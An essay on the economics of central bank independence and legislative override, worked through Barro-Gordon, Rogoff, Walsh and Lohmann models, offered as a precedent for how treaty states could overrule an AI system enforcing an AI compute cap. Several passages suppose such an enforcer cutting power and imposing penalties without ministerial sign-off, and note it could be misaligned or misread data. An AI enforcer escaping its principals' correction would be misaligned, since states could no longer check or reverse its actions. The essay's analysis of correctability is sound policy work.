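# Central bank independence with legislative override as a precedent for a correctable AI treaty enforcer

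## What do an independent central bank and an AI treaty enforcer have in common?

A central bank is the public body that issues a country's money and manages the cost of borrowing it. The best known are the Federal Reserve in the United States, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. It works mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. Lowering the rate leads households and firms to borrow and spend more, while raising it leads them to hold back, which slows the rise in prices. Many countries now let the central bank make these decisions without asking the government first, which economists call central bank independence. But a legislature grants that independence by law, and it can usually change the law or find another way to get its wishes obeyed.

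People who think about governing artificial intelligence have become interested in this arrangement. If states agree to limit dangerous AI development, they might one day have an AI system enforce the agreement, and they would then have to decide how easily they could overrule that system. Economists have studied the central bank version of this problem for about fifty years.

### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

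Almost all central banks promise low inflation. The OECD's *Central banks' governance and operations* compares twelve of them and lists stable prices or stable purchasing power in the mandate of each.

People act on the bank's promise before the bank does. A union and an employer who both expect prices to rise by 2 percent next year will agree on a raise of about 2 percent. If prices instead rise by 4 percent, an hour of work costs the employer about 2 percent less in real terms than either side planned, so the firm hires more people and unemployment falls. When the contract runs out, the union asks for the lost 2 percent back, plus whatever inflation it has learned to expect, and hiring returns to where it was while prices keep rising. In *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2010) pointed out that such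 gains can help in an election campaign even though they soon disappear.

This problem can arise even when policymakers have no election to win. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that a policymaker with discretion fails even if it wants what the public wants, understands how policy affects the economy and takes the whole future into account. Discretion here means choosing the policy that looks best at each moment, without a binding prior commitment.

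In this argument, the best policy before anyone signs a wage contract is to announce low inflation. Once the contracts are signed, the expectations behind them are fixed, and a little surprise inflation would lower unemployment while doing almost no harm. The policymaker's best choice is then to break the promise. But workers and firms can foresee this, so they expect higher inflation from the start and write it into their contracts, which removes the surprise. Inflation settles at the level where a further increase would do as much harm as the extra jobs would do good, and unemployment is the same as it would have been with stable prices. Economists call this inflation bias, meaning extra average inflation that brings no lasting gain in output or jobs.

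The general name for the problem is time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a certain flood plain and says it will not pay for dams there. If people build anyway, the dams become worth their cost and the government will build them. People expect this, so they build the houses. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everybody copy it, but an inventor who expected that would not have bothered to invent it. Few people would seriously propose abolishing patents on existing inventions, and Kydland and Prescott thought that discretionary monetary policy deserved the same suspicion.

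Kydland and Prescott said that policymakers are not "stupid or evil". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, likewise stresses that their case against discretion does not depend on any conflict between a government and its citizens. Their inflation example does assume that people forecast policy correctly on average, which they admitted economists still disputed. They replied that the case against discretion requires only that the public have some idea of how policymakers respond to events, which seems a fair description of how unions and bond traders behave.

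### Rules against discretion

The 1977 paper joined an old debate about rules and discretion. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) recounts that in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, the "currency school" wanted the quantity of money to follow the country's gold automatically, while the "banking school" wanted to trust the judgement of those in charge. The currency school won with the Bank Act of 1844, which strictly limited the notes that the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. The limit remained law, but in several later crises the Bank lent past it to meet the demand for cash, and Parliament typically passed an act afterwards to indemnify the Bank.

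Henry Simons, an economist at Chicago, revived the case for rules in the 1930s. Milton Friedman later proposed that the money supply grow at a constant rate, an idea he took to a committee of Congress in 1958, according to Dellas and Tavlas in *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion*. Friedman thought that the Federal Reserve had often destabilised the economy and that a rule would help it withstand political pressure. Fischer describes a weakness in Friedman's case. If a rule is good, a policymaker with full discretion can follow it anyway and keep the freedom to depart from it when circumstances change. Kydland and Prescott answered that this freedom is itself harmful, because the public knows the policymaker has it.

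They proposed instead a rule simple enough for anyone to see when a policymaker deviates from it, together with institutions that make the rule slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". For instance, Congress might legislate monetary rules that take effect only after two years. They left open who would declare the emergency, and a good deal of the later literature addresses that question.

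Legislators cannot write a rule that covers everything, because they cannot foresee everything. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper he gave in December 1986, Rogoff observed that economists probably knew much more about how to respond to an oil shock than they had in 1960. A war might justify suspending almost any monetary rule, but a law that allowed for war would have to define war, and a vaguer clause would invite abuse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that a crude rule can leave a country worse off than discretion would, because output swings too widely when nobody is allowed to respond to events.

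Delegation offered a way between the two. Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, compares it to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the sirens. Politicians who know they will want easy money later can hand the decision now to people who do not face the next election. Delegation differs from a rule because the delegate still exercises judgement. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, note that a true monetary rule would need only a technical institute to carry it out, not an independent central bank.

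Investors seem to respond to a transfer of this kind. When the British government announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would become independent, yields on long-term government bonds fell sharply. Bernanke attributes the fall to investors expecting lower inflation and worrying less about it. This is one episode, and other things move bond prices too, but investors would have had little reason to react to a promise they already believed.

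### Who keeps the last word

Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence, and their terms are still used. A bank has goal independence if it can choose its own aims, such as putting steady output ahead of steady prices. It has instrument independence if it can set interest rates, or use its other tools, without instruction. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand of their day had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its target but the bank chose how to reach it. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind. A 2019 speech from the Boston Fed called the two the "what" and the "how" of monetary policy. Bernanke reports a broad consensus that elected authorities should set the "what" and leave the "how" to the bank.

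Even the how comes with strings, and early advocates of independence wanted them. David Ricardo, the British economist, proposed to take the issuing of paper money away from ministers and give it to commissioners who would never lend to the government. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence* quotes the passage in which he lets a vote of one or both Houses of Parliament, and nothing else, remove them. Today a legislature or government can reach a central bank through four channels:

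- Statute: the legislature can amend or repeal the law behind the bank, although the treaty that protects the European Central Bank changes only if every signatory consents.
- Mandate: it can change what the bank must aim at, as Congress did in 1977 when it gave the Federal Reserve its present goals of maximum employment and stable prices.
- Appointment and removal: it can choose who runs the bank, and in Australia, India, Switzerland and Turkey the OECD finds that the executive alone can both appoint and dismiss the governor.
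- Direct instruction: in some countries a minister can order a particular decision, whereas Sweden's constitution forbids any public authority to determine how the central bank decides monetary policy.

An override is any lawful use of these channels to set aside, suspend or replace the bank's decisions. A principal is whoever delegates a power and may take it back. A central bank's principal is usually a legislature, and a treaty's principals are the states that signed it.

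### An AI system that enforces a treaty

An AI enforcer is an AI system that parties to an international agreement empower to detect violations and apply agreed penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that such a system might enforce. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps AI training, the computation that turns data into a working model. Training is measured in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have exceeded the limit. To make the cap checkable, the coalition would require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth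 of hardware in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

People run that scheme. Inspectors have physical access to the chips, a technical body coordinates the checks, and an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs it all. Other proposals would automate some of this work. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) surveyed eight proposals for AI agreements and found kill-switches in four of them, along with several designs for chips that would enforce limits automatically. They divide such an agreement into its rules, an institution that enforces them and penalises violations, and the technical machinery for checking compliance. A kill-switch is part of the machinery, while an AI enforcer would also take over much of the institution's job.

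Suppose, then, that the parties to a cap like this one let an AI system do the judging as well. The system reads power and network measurements from every monitored data centre and reruns a sample of the jobs that operators have declared. One day it concludes that a company has hidden a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among ordinary workloads. It cuts the power to that cluster and sets off the trade penalties that the parties agreed on beforehand, and no minister has to sign anything. (If the parties could write down in advance exactly what counts as a violation, and trusted the measurements, a tripwire would do. They need something with judgement for the reason that a country needs a central bank and not just Debelle and Fischer's technical institute.)

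Governments might want this because penalties are time-inconsistent too. Before any violation, every party gains if punishment looks certain, because that deters cheating. After a violation, punishment is less appealing. The forbidden model already exists, trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, and the offender may be an ally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that cutting off computing power can do wider harm, because by then AI systems may be supporting critical services. Waiving the penalty just this once will look sensible, and a government that is thinking of cheating can predict that. Fear of encouraging more cheating will sometimes be enough to make governments impose the penalty anyway. But Rogoff judged that the equivalent force in monetary policy, a government's concern for its reputation, can be quite fragile.

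The parties to the treaty are thus in the position of Rogoff's Congress, which delegates monetary policy to someone tough on inflation and then, once the public has fixed its expectations, sincerely wishes he were less tough. Like Congress, the parties will want their delegated power back at the wrong moment.

They will also want to be able to take it back at the right moment. Rogoff's example is a country that must suddenly pay for a war, with a central bank that cares only about inflation and refuses to help. An AI enforcer could misread its data and shut down a hospital's computing. It could keep applying a threshold that better algorithms have made obsolete. Or it could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its principals intended, and this may be hard to detect from outside. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty why an AI system made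 a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They want a halt to advanced AI, so they have reason to stress the danger, but the opacity they describe is a problem for anyone who would appoint an AI system to police their cap.

Justified and unjustified overrides can look the same from outside. A government that forces a rate cut before an election will say there is an emergency, and a treaty party that spares its ally will say the detector made a mistake. Sometimes these claims will be true. A law or treaty therefore can't simply permit justified overrides and forbid the rest, but it can set the override cost, which is everything that those who override must give up politically, legally and materially to do so.

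If the principals can override their delegate without any difficulty, delegation changes nothing, because everyone expects them to step in whenever they are tempted. Credibility is the degree to which others expect an announced policy or penalty to be carried out, and such a delegate has none. If an override is prohibitively difficult, credibility is as high as it can be, but the principals lose flexibility, the ability to depart from an announced policy when circumstances make it harmful, and must accept whatever the delegate does. The questions are therefore how difficult an override should be and whether it should be as difficult in an emergency as on a whim.

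## Why appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does?

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) turned Kydland and Prescott's argument about broken promises into a model that predicts a country's inflation rate. Barro and Gordon wanted to explain why US inflation was higher than anyone could justify, and why the Federal Reserve kept loosening policy when unemployment rose, although the theory of the day implied that people would see this coming and that it would not reduce unemployment. They showed that a rational policymaker who shares the public's wishes would do the same, whereas many people had concluded that policymakers were irrational.

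### Two equations

The first equation describes the economy:

y = π − πe + ε

Here y is output, in percent above or below its normal level, π is inflation, and πe is the inflation people expected when they signed their wage contracts. If inflation matches what people expected, the two terms cancel and output is normal. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by one percent. The last term, ε, is a supply shock, an unforeseen event that moves output away from its normal level. A jump in the oil price makes ε negative.

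The second equation gives society's loss, a measure of how unhappy the public is with the result:

loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

The public dislikes inflation in proportion to its square, so 4 percent is four times as bad as 2 percent. Inflation figures in this section are distances from the best rate, so for a country that prefers 2 percent, zero means 2 percent. The public also dislikes output that differs from k, a level somewhat above normal, and λ is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation.

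Normal output is too low in this model because income taxes and unemployment benefits, which Barro and Gordon call distortions, lead people to work and produce less than would be best for everybody. The public would therefore welcome a little more output. If this shortfall, k, were zero, nobody would be tempted to create surprise inflation.

Barro and Gordon wrote their model in terms of unemployment, and their policymaker had to choose inflation without seeing the current shock. The version here is close to the one in Persson and Tabellini's *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (2024) for a central bank with interest rates above zero. People sign wage contracts first, then the shock arrives, and the bank chooses inflation last. This order lets the bank respond usefully to events that the contracts did not allow for.

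### Where the extra inflation comes from

Take a policymaker with discretion and with exactly the public's loss function. When it acts, πe is already fixed. A little more inflation costs 2π at the margin and brings a gain in output worth 2λ(k − y), so the policymaker stops where the two are equal:

π = λ(k − y)

It therefore inflates in proportion to how far output falls short of k. Putting the first equation in place of y and solving for π gives

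π = λ(πe + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

People know the policymaker thinks this way and forecast accordingly. Because the shock averages zero, expected inflation must satisfy πe = λ(πe + k) / (1 + λ), whose only solution is πe = λk.

Average inflation is then λk, and since people expected it, average output is simply normal. This λk is the inflation bias.

With λ = 1, k = 1 and, for now, no shocks, the policymaker's best choice would be 0.5 if people expected zero inflation, so they would not go on expecting zero. If they expected 0.5, its best choice would be 0.75, and if they expected 0.75, it would be 0.875. Expectations settle at 1, where the policymaker's best choice is the inflation people expect.

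The loss at that point is 2, half from inflation and half from output that is still below k. Keeping a promise of zero inflation would reduce the loss to 1, and breaking that promise while people still believed it would reduce the loss to 0.5. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, ranked these three outcomes in the same order and called the gain from breaking a promise the temptation.

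They also asked whether concern for its reputation could make a policymaker keep its promises. They assumed that after a broken promise, people expect the high discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust the policymaker again. In their version, this punishment is as large as the temptation but comes one period later, so a policymaker who discounts the future at all will break a promise of zero inflation and can keep only a promise of somewhat higher inflation. This result depends on the loss function. With the numbers above, the punishment is 1 and the temptation only 0.5, so a patient policymaker would keep its promise.

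A government that may be out of office next year may not be patient enough to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon list other ways reputation can fail. If everyone knows when the game ends, the policymaker gains by cheating in the last period, and because people expect this, they don't trust the policymaker in earlier periods either. A rise in unemployment can make it worthwhile to cheat once. And if the public cannot tell bad policy from bad luck, the policymaker will blame luck for the results of bad policy.

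The formula λk also predicts when inflation will be high. Barro and Gordon noted that the normal rate of unemployment in the United States had risen over the previous 10 to 15 years, which in their model makes surprise inflation more attractive and so raises average inflation. Higher taxes have a similar effect. Government debt also makes surprise inflation tempting. The American government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, and Barro and Gordon estimated that each percent of surprise inflation would have cut the real value of that debt by about $10 billion.

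### What shocks do to a strict rule

A law requiring zero inflation looks like the answer only when there are no shocks. Consider an example in which λ = 1 and k = 1, as before, and the shock ε in any year is 0 with probability 0.9, +6 with probability 0.05 and −6 with probability 0.05.

In the bad year, if the bank holds inflation at zero, output falls by the full 6 percent and the loss is 7², or 49. If the bank unexpectedly lets prices rise by 3 percent, output falls by only 3 percent and the loss is 9 + 16, or 25. The loss is lower because each miss is squared, so two moderate misses add up to less than one large one. The ideal rule, π = −λε / (1 + λ), keeps inflation at zero on average but offsets part of each shock, which is half when λ is 1.

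A policymaker with discretion offsets the same share of the shock, but the inflation bias still raises inflation. In the bad year, inflation is 4 percent and output is 3 percent below normal.

| Policy | Loss with no shock | Loss when ε = +6 | Loss when ε = −6 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule that responds to shocks | 1 | 13 | 25 | 2.80 |
| Discretion | 2 | 8 | 32 | 3.80 |
| Rigid zero inflation | 1 | 25 | 49 | 4.60 |

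The rigid rule does worse than discretion here even though it removes the inflation bias entirely. The ranking depends on the size of the shocks and would reverse if they were +3 and −3, with a loss of 1.90 under the rigid rule and 2.45 under discretion.

The ideal rule does better than both, but it also depends on the bank keeping a promise. Once people had signed contracts in the belief that the bank would follow the rule, the bank would want to add half a point of inflation in every kind of year. To forbid that, a law would have to list every possible shock in advance, which no legislature can do.

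### Rogoff's banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes keeping discretion but giving it to a conservative central banker, someone who gives inflation more weight, relative to output, than society does. In the notation here, the government appoints a banker who minimises π² + b(y − k)², where b is smaller than λ.

The derivation goes through as before with b in place of λ. Average inflation falls from λk to bk. The banker also offsets a smaller share of each shock, b / (1 + b) where society would want λ / (1 + λ). Society judges the results by its own λ, so in the example its expected loss is

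1 + b² + 3.6(1 + b²) / (1 + b)²

The 1 is the loss from normal output being below k, which monetary policy cannot remove. The b² comes from average inflation, and the last term comes from the shocks, whose average square is 3.6.

| b | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Expected loss, including the fixed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.60 | 4.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.45 | 3.51 |
| 0.51 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 3.25 |
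| 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.84 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 3.80 |

The best banker has a b of about 0.51, so she minds inflation roughly twice as much, relative to output, as the public does. She brings the expected loss down to about 3.25, a little over halfway from discretion to the ideal rule.

The best b lies between the two ends. A banker with b = 1 has the same preferences as the public, so she responds to shocks exactly as the public would like, and a slightly different response would do almost no harm. Lowering b to 0.9 raises the loss from shocks by less than 0.01 but cuts the loss from average inflation from 1 to 0.81. The government should therefore pick someone at least a little tougher on inflation than the public.

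A banker with b = 0 cares only about inflation. She behaves exactly like the rigid rule and lets each shock fall wholly on output. Raising b to 0.1 adds only 0.01 in average inflation and cuts the loss from shocks from 3.60 to about 3.00. Rogoff proved the general result with an envelope theorem, which formalizes the observation that small moves away from a best point do almost no harm. His ideal banker puts "a large, but finite, weight on inflation".

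In a bad year, this central banker still does only slightly better than discretion. When ε is −6, she allows inflation of about 2.5 percent, output falls by 4 percent, and the loss is 31, compared with 32 under discretion and 25 under the ideal rule. The public would by then prefer inflation of about 3.8 percent, and a later version of the model lets the government overrule her in such a case if it accepts a penalty. The parties to an AI treaty could follow Rogoff's approach and build an enforcer that weighs violations more heavily than they do. It would deter more cheating, but it would be too harsh in cases where leniency was right.

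How tough the banker should be depends on the country. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, divide society's loss into a credibility part and a flexibility part, shown in the two middle columns of the table above. The banker should be tougher when the temptation to inflate is stronger, and milder when shocks are larger. In the example, doubling k lowers the best b to about 0.29, while doubling the average square of the shocks raises it to about 0.63. They also find that the more a public cares about unemployment relative to inflation, the further its banker's views should be from the public's, because such a public is known to face a greater temptation to inflate.

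In the model, the bank can also be partly independent. Policy minimises a weighted average of the banker's loss and society's loss, and the weight on the banker's loss measures her independence. Only the product of her independence and her extra dislike of inflation affects policy, so more of one can make up for less of the other. In the example, a fully independent banker should weigh inflation about twice as heavily as the public does. If her loss gets only half the weight, she should weigh inflation nearly three times as heavily as the public does.

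The evidence for these predictions is thin. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts tested them on nineteen industrial countries between 1960 and 1993, and only one of their four explanatory factors, the benefit from surprise inflation, was statistically significant. They also had no direct measure of how conservative each country's bankers were. They assumed that the bankers' conservatism made up for the part of legal independence that their factors left unexplained, so the test is weak even where it succeeds.

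### Paying the banker, or moving the target

Barro and Gordon came close to Rogoff's idea in a footnote to the first of their 1983 papers. They observed that society might do better with a policymaker whose preferences differ from its own, such as one who gives infinite weight to inflation, gives no weight to unemployment, or regards the normal level of unemployment as ideal. All three do equally well in their model because policymakers cannot respond to shocks they have not seen.

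They give different results when shocks are visible. A policymaker who ignores unemployment, or who cares infinitely more about inflation, is the b = 0 banker, with a loss of 4.60. A banker who has the public's own λ but is content with normal output has a loss of 2.80, because she has no reason to spring a surprise and she offsets shocks exactly as the public would wish. Such a banker is hard to find because the taxes that hold output down are real, which gives anyone who cares about the public a good reason to want more output.

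Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to use a banker with ordinary preferences. He treated the government as an employer and asked what contract would lead the banker to do what society wants. In the standard model, the answer is to tie her rewards to inflation. Here she would pay a penalty of 2λk for each point of inflation, which with λ = 1 and k = 1 is a penalty of 2. She then minimises

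π² + λ(y − k)² + 2λkπ

The marginal penalty exactly cancels the gain that k gives her from extra inflation, so she chooses π = −λy, which does not depend on k. People expect zero inflation, she offsets half of each shock, and the expected loss is 2.80.

Walsh's penalty does better than Rogoff's banker because k adds the same amount to the temptation to inflate, regardless of shocks to the economy. A constant penalty per point of inflation removes that amount without changing the response to shocks. Rogoff's banker objects more strongly than the public does to each further point of inflation, so she holds back most in a slump, when some inflation would be useful. Walsh also found that his contract works when the central bank knows things about the economy that the government does not, because the government only has to look at the inflation figure.

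*Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) shows that an inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's contract without any payments. The bank's target is the best inflation rate minus the inflation bias. In the example, the target is −1. The banker minimises (π + λk)² + λ(y − k)², and the first square expands to π² + 2λkπ + λ²k². The middle term is Walsh's penalty and the last is a constant, so she behaves exactly as she would under his contract, and the loss is again 2.80.

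In a country where 2 percent inflation is best, the bank would have a target of 1 percent and would miss it on average. Svensson accepted this and thought targets were much easier to put into practice than contracts. Governments seem to have agreed, at least about targets in general. Persson and Tabellini count five countries that adopted inflation targeting between 1990 and 1993, starting with New Zealand.

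The contract is awkward. When ε is −6, the banker rightly lets inflation reach 3 percent but pays a penalty of 6. When ε is +6, prices fall by 3 percent and she collects a bonus of 6. A finance minister would struggle to explain either payment to voters. The government must also be willing to collect the penalty in a year when it welcomes the inflation, and critics of delegation doubt that governments can be held to any such arrangement.

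Both schemes require the government to know the size of the temptation. If k were really 2 and the government set the penalty for a k of 1, inflation would still average 1 percent. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* adds that a charge proportional to inflation is right only for a bank that shares society's preferences, and that other banks need more complicated incentives. Two economists had also argued that Walsh's contract is no longer the best one when the government minds what it costs. In *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, Chortareas and Miller (2006) reply that this result depends on neglecting the condition that any contract must pay enough for someone to take the job.

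Even the direction of the correction can change. Since the financial crisis of 2008, central banks have spent years with interest rates near zero, unable to cut much further. A bank in that position wants people to expect more inflation, which would make borrowing cheaper in real terms, but it has trouble convincing them. Persson and Tabellini add this problem to the old one in their model. Under their contract, the bank is judged on inflation only when rates are above zero, and its target is higher than the best inflation rate, whereas Svensson's was lower. They doubt that this calls for large changes to the targets in use, but a government that followed the 1995 recipe in such conditions would be correcting in the wrong direction.

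### The case for keeping Rogoff's banker

*Rogoff's "Conservative" Central Banker Restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) gives a reason to appoint Rogoff's banker, even though that leaves a loss of 3.25 and a contract or a target can bring it down to 2.80. In the model so far, people learn nothing about the shock until they have signed their wage contracts. In practice they often know something. A union that bargains in December may already have seen the oil price rise through the autumn, and it will guess that the central bank will respond. The inflation bias then changes with the news, so Herrendorf and Lockwood call it stochastic.

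In the extreme case, wage setters foresee the whole of a −6 shock. Under discretion they expect inflation of λ(k − ε), or 7 percent. The bank delivers it, but output still falls by 6 percent because wage setters expected the inflation. Walsh's penalty of 2 was meant to offset the ordinary temptation to inflate, so it lowers inflation only from 7 percent to 6.

If the job goes to a banker with b = 0.5 who faces a penalty of 1, the right size for her smaller bias, inflation is 3 percent, output is the same, and society's loss is 58 instead of 85. The drawback is that she responds too little to the unexpected part of a shock. When wage setters know some but not all of what is coming, the best arrangement combines a penalty with a banker who is moderately tougher on inflation than the public.

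A government could avoid this compromise by writing a penalty that changes with the news. But it would have to specify in advance which news counts and how much the penalty should change in response, which is the same task legislators fail at when they try to write a complete monetary rule. Herrendorf and Lockwood's case for the conservative banker depends on this difficulty. She is worth appointing if the government cannot make the terms of delegation depend on everything relevant, and if the terms it can set do not remove the changing bias.

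Svensson found a similar limit. When a slump in output lasts for several years, the bias toward inflation varies with the state of the economy, and a constant inflation target removes only its average. A target that varies with the economy removes the bias completely but leaves inflation too variable. He found that the bank could still achieve the same result as the ideal rule if the government gave that varying target to a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, as Rogoff proposed.

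## How costly should it be for a government to overrule its central bank?

Rogoff's banker does too little in a deep slump, and the government that appointed her cannot correct her. In Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the government still appoints a conservative banker, but it can overrule or dismiss her if it accepts a cost, c.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, summarise Lohmann's main result. A government that can choose both the central banker's preferences and the cost of overruling the banker does better than it would with either an independent banker who shares the public's preferences or a conservative banker whom it can never overrule.

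The override cost c is measured in the same units as society's loss. A c of 0.56 is as bad for the government as inflation 0.75 percentage points away from the best rate. The cost might be a hostile debate in parliament, the governor's public resignation, or the higher interest that lenders demand afterwards.

### The order of moves

1. The government appoints the banker and fixes c, for instance by writing the override procedure into law.
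2. Workers and firms form their expectations and sign wage contracts.
3. The shock arrives, and both the banker and the government see it.
4. The banker chooses inflation.
5. The government accepts her choice, or pays c and chooses inflation itself.

The last move is the place to start. By then expectations are fixed, so the government wants the same inflation as a policymaker with discretion:

π* = λ(πe + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

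If the banker has chosen some other rate π, society's loss is higher than it need be by

(1 + λ)(π − π*)²

The government overrules her only if this is more than c. With λ = 1, it leaves her alone as long as her choice is within √(c/2) of the rate it wants.

The banker knows this when she sets inflation. Suppose she aims for zero inflation whatever happens to output, like the banker with b = 0 in the earlier tables. If zero is close enough to what the government wants, she chooses zero. Otherwise she moves inflation just far enough from zero to keep the government from overruling her, because it would set inflation even further from zero.

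With c = 0.56, she has to stay within 0.53 points of the government's preferred inflation rate. In an ordinary year the government prefers about 0.53 percent, so she can just keep inflation at zero. When ε is −6, the government prefers 3.53 percent. If she insisted on zero, the government would overrule her, because that would cut the loss from about 50 to about 25 and add a penalty of only 0.56. So she allows 3.00 percent. Adding the last 0.53 points would reduce the loss by 0.56, which the penalty would cancel, so the government lets her decision stand. When ε is +6, the government wants prices to fall by 2.47 percent and she lets them fall by 1.94 percent.

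Society's loss in the slump is then 25.4. It was 31 with Rogoff's best banker and 32 under discretion.

### Too cheap and too dear

The table shows what happens at other override costs, with the same banker and the same shocks.

| Override cost c | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation when ε = −6 | Loss when ε = −6 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 3.80 |
| 0.125 | 0.53 | 3.53 | 28.6 | 3.13 |
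| 0.56 | 0 | 3.00 | 25.4 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.11 | 28.9 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.29 | 34.9 | 3.85 |
| Override impossible | 0 | 0 | 49.0 | 4.60 |

When c is zero, the banker has to do exactly what the government wants, so the result is the same as under discretion.

A small override cost reduces the inflation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Even in an ordinary year, the government would like some surprise inflation, and it would gain about 0.55 by overruling a banker who held inflation at zero. If the cost c is less than 0.55, the banker has to allow some inflation every year to keep her independence. People come to expect it, and part of the inflation bias returns. At c = 0.125, average inflation is 0.55 percent, a little more than half of what it is under discretion.

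When c is above 0.55, the banker can ignore the government in ordinary years without being overruled. Raising c further affects only crises, where it lets her do less. Each extra point of c adds a point to the loss in a crisis and, because crises come in one year out of ten, 0.1 to the expected loss. The advantage over discretion disappears by about c = 9.5. Above about 12 she ignores booms, and from 24.5 she ignores slumps as well, because even in a slump overruling her is not worth the cost to the government.

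The expected loss is lowest, at 2.90, when c is about 0.49. This is slightly below the point where the threat of an override starts to affect ordinary years, but the resulting few hundredths of a point of inflation in those years do almost no harm. The override closes about nine-tenths of the gap between discretion and the ideal rule, whose loss is 2.80, while Rogoff's best banker closes a little over half of it.

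These results depend heavily on the example's shocks, which are either absent or enormous. Suppose instead that every year brings a shock of +1.9 or −1.9, with equal probability. The average square is still 3.6, so Rogoff's best banker still has an expected loss of 3.25. But a banker who aims for zero inflation now has an expected loss of about 3.40, even at the best override cost. No year is quiet enough to leave her alone, and an override cost low enough to make her respond to bad years also brings back the bias. The power to overrule is most valuable when disasters are rare and clearly different from ordinary shocks.

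### A power that nobody uses

In this model the government never overrules the banker, because she can work out how much she must concede to avoid it, and she prefers conceding that much to losing control. The government therefore never incurs the cost c, but the whole improvement comes from the threat of overruling her.

An absence of overrides does not show whether the override power works. There are none at c = 0.56, where the banker responds to slumps almost as the public would like, and none at c = 30, where she does not respond at all. Some real central bank laws contain override powers that have gone unused for decades, and these may be working perfectly or may be worthless. To tell which, one has to look at what the bank does in a crisis.

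The model also assumes that the banker knows c exactly. If she believes it is 0.56 when it is really 0.4, she concedes too little in the next slump and the government overrules her. So even if c is well chosen, overrides may occur in practice because one side misjudged the other.

In a crisis, the loss is always exactly c higher than the government could have made it. At c = 0.56, the banker leaves 0.56 uncorrected, and at c = 10 she leaves 10. She has no reason to do better, because the government wouldn't act on a smaller error. In other years the error may be smaller than c but never larger. The override cost is therefore also the largest error the government agrees to tolerate. Treaty parties who set a high override cost for an AI enforcer are likewise agreeing to tolerate larger mistakes from it, whether or not they think of it that way.

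### A rule with an escape clause

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, reached a similar arrangement by starting from rules. They considered events too rare to write rules for, such as wars, jumps in commodity prices and financial panics. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, economists broadly agreed on what a central bank's general response to a crash should be, but nobody could say with much confidence how much money to leave in the system once share prices had settled at a lower level.

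Their central bank follows a simple rule in normal times and may depart from it if it pays a fixed penalty. This is an escape clause, a provision that allows departure from a rule under stated conditions or at a stated cost. The penalty might be a smaller bonus for the bankers or "endless Congressional testimony". Flood and Isard did not want a conservative banker. The rule already keeps inflation down in normal times, so they wanted someone who shares the public's preferences and will judge correctly when to break it. (In a comment under the same title, Lohmann (1990), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, published a correction to their paper.)

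They showed that such a mixture can work better than either a rigid rule or full discretion. In their example, shocks are spread evenly between −U and U, and society gives equal weight to output and prices. The mixture is best whenever k, the shortfall in output that tempts the policymaker, is smaller than U; otherwise the rigid rule is best.

In the running example, let the rule be zero inflation and the penalty 0.56. In ordinary years the bank would gain only 0.55 by breaking the rule, so it complies. In a slump it breaks the rule and allows 3.53 percent inflation, the full amount the public wants by then. The expected loss is 2.85 if the penalty hurts only the banker, as Flood and Isard assumed. If the penalty is a real loss to society, it adds 0.56 in one year out of ten and brings the total to 2.91, the same as in Lohmann's model. In Lohmann's model the government tolerates an error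 worth c and incurs no penalty, while in Flood and Isard's model society gets the full correction but loses c through the penalty.

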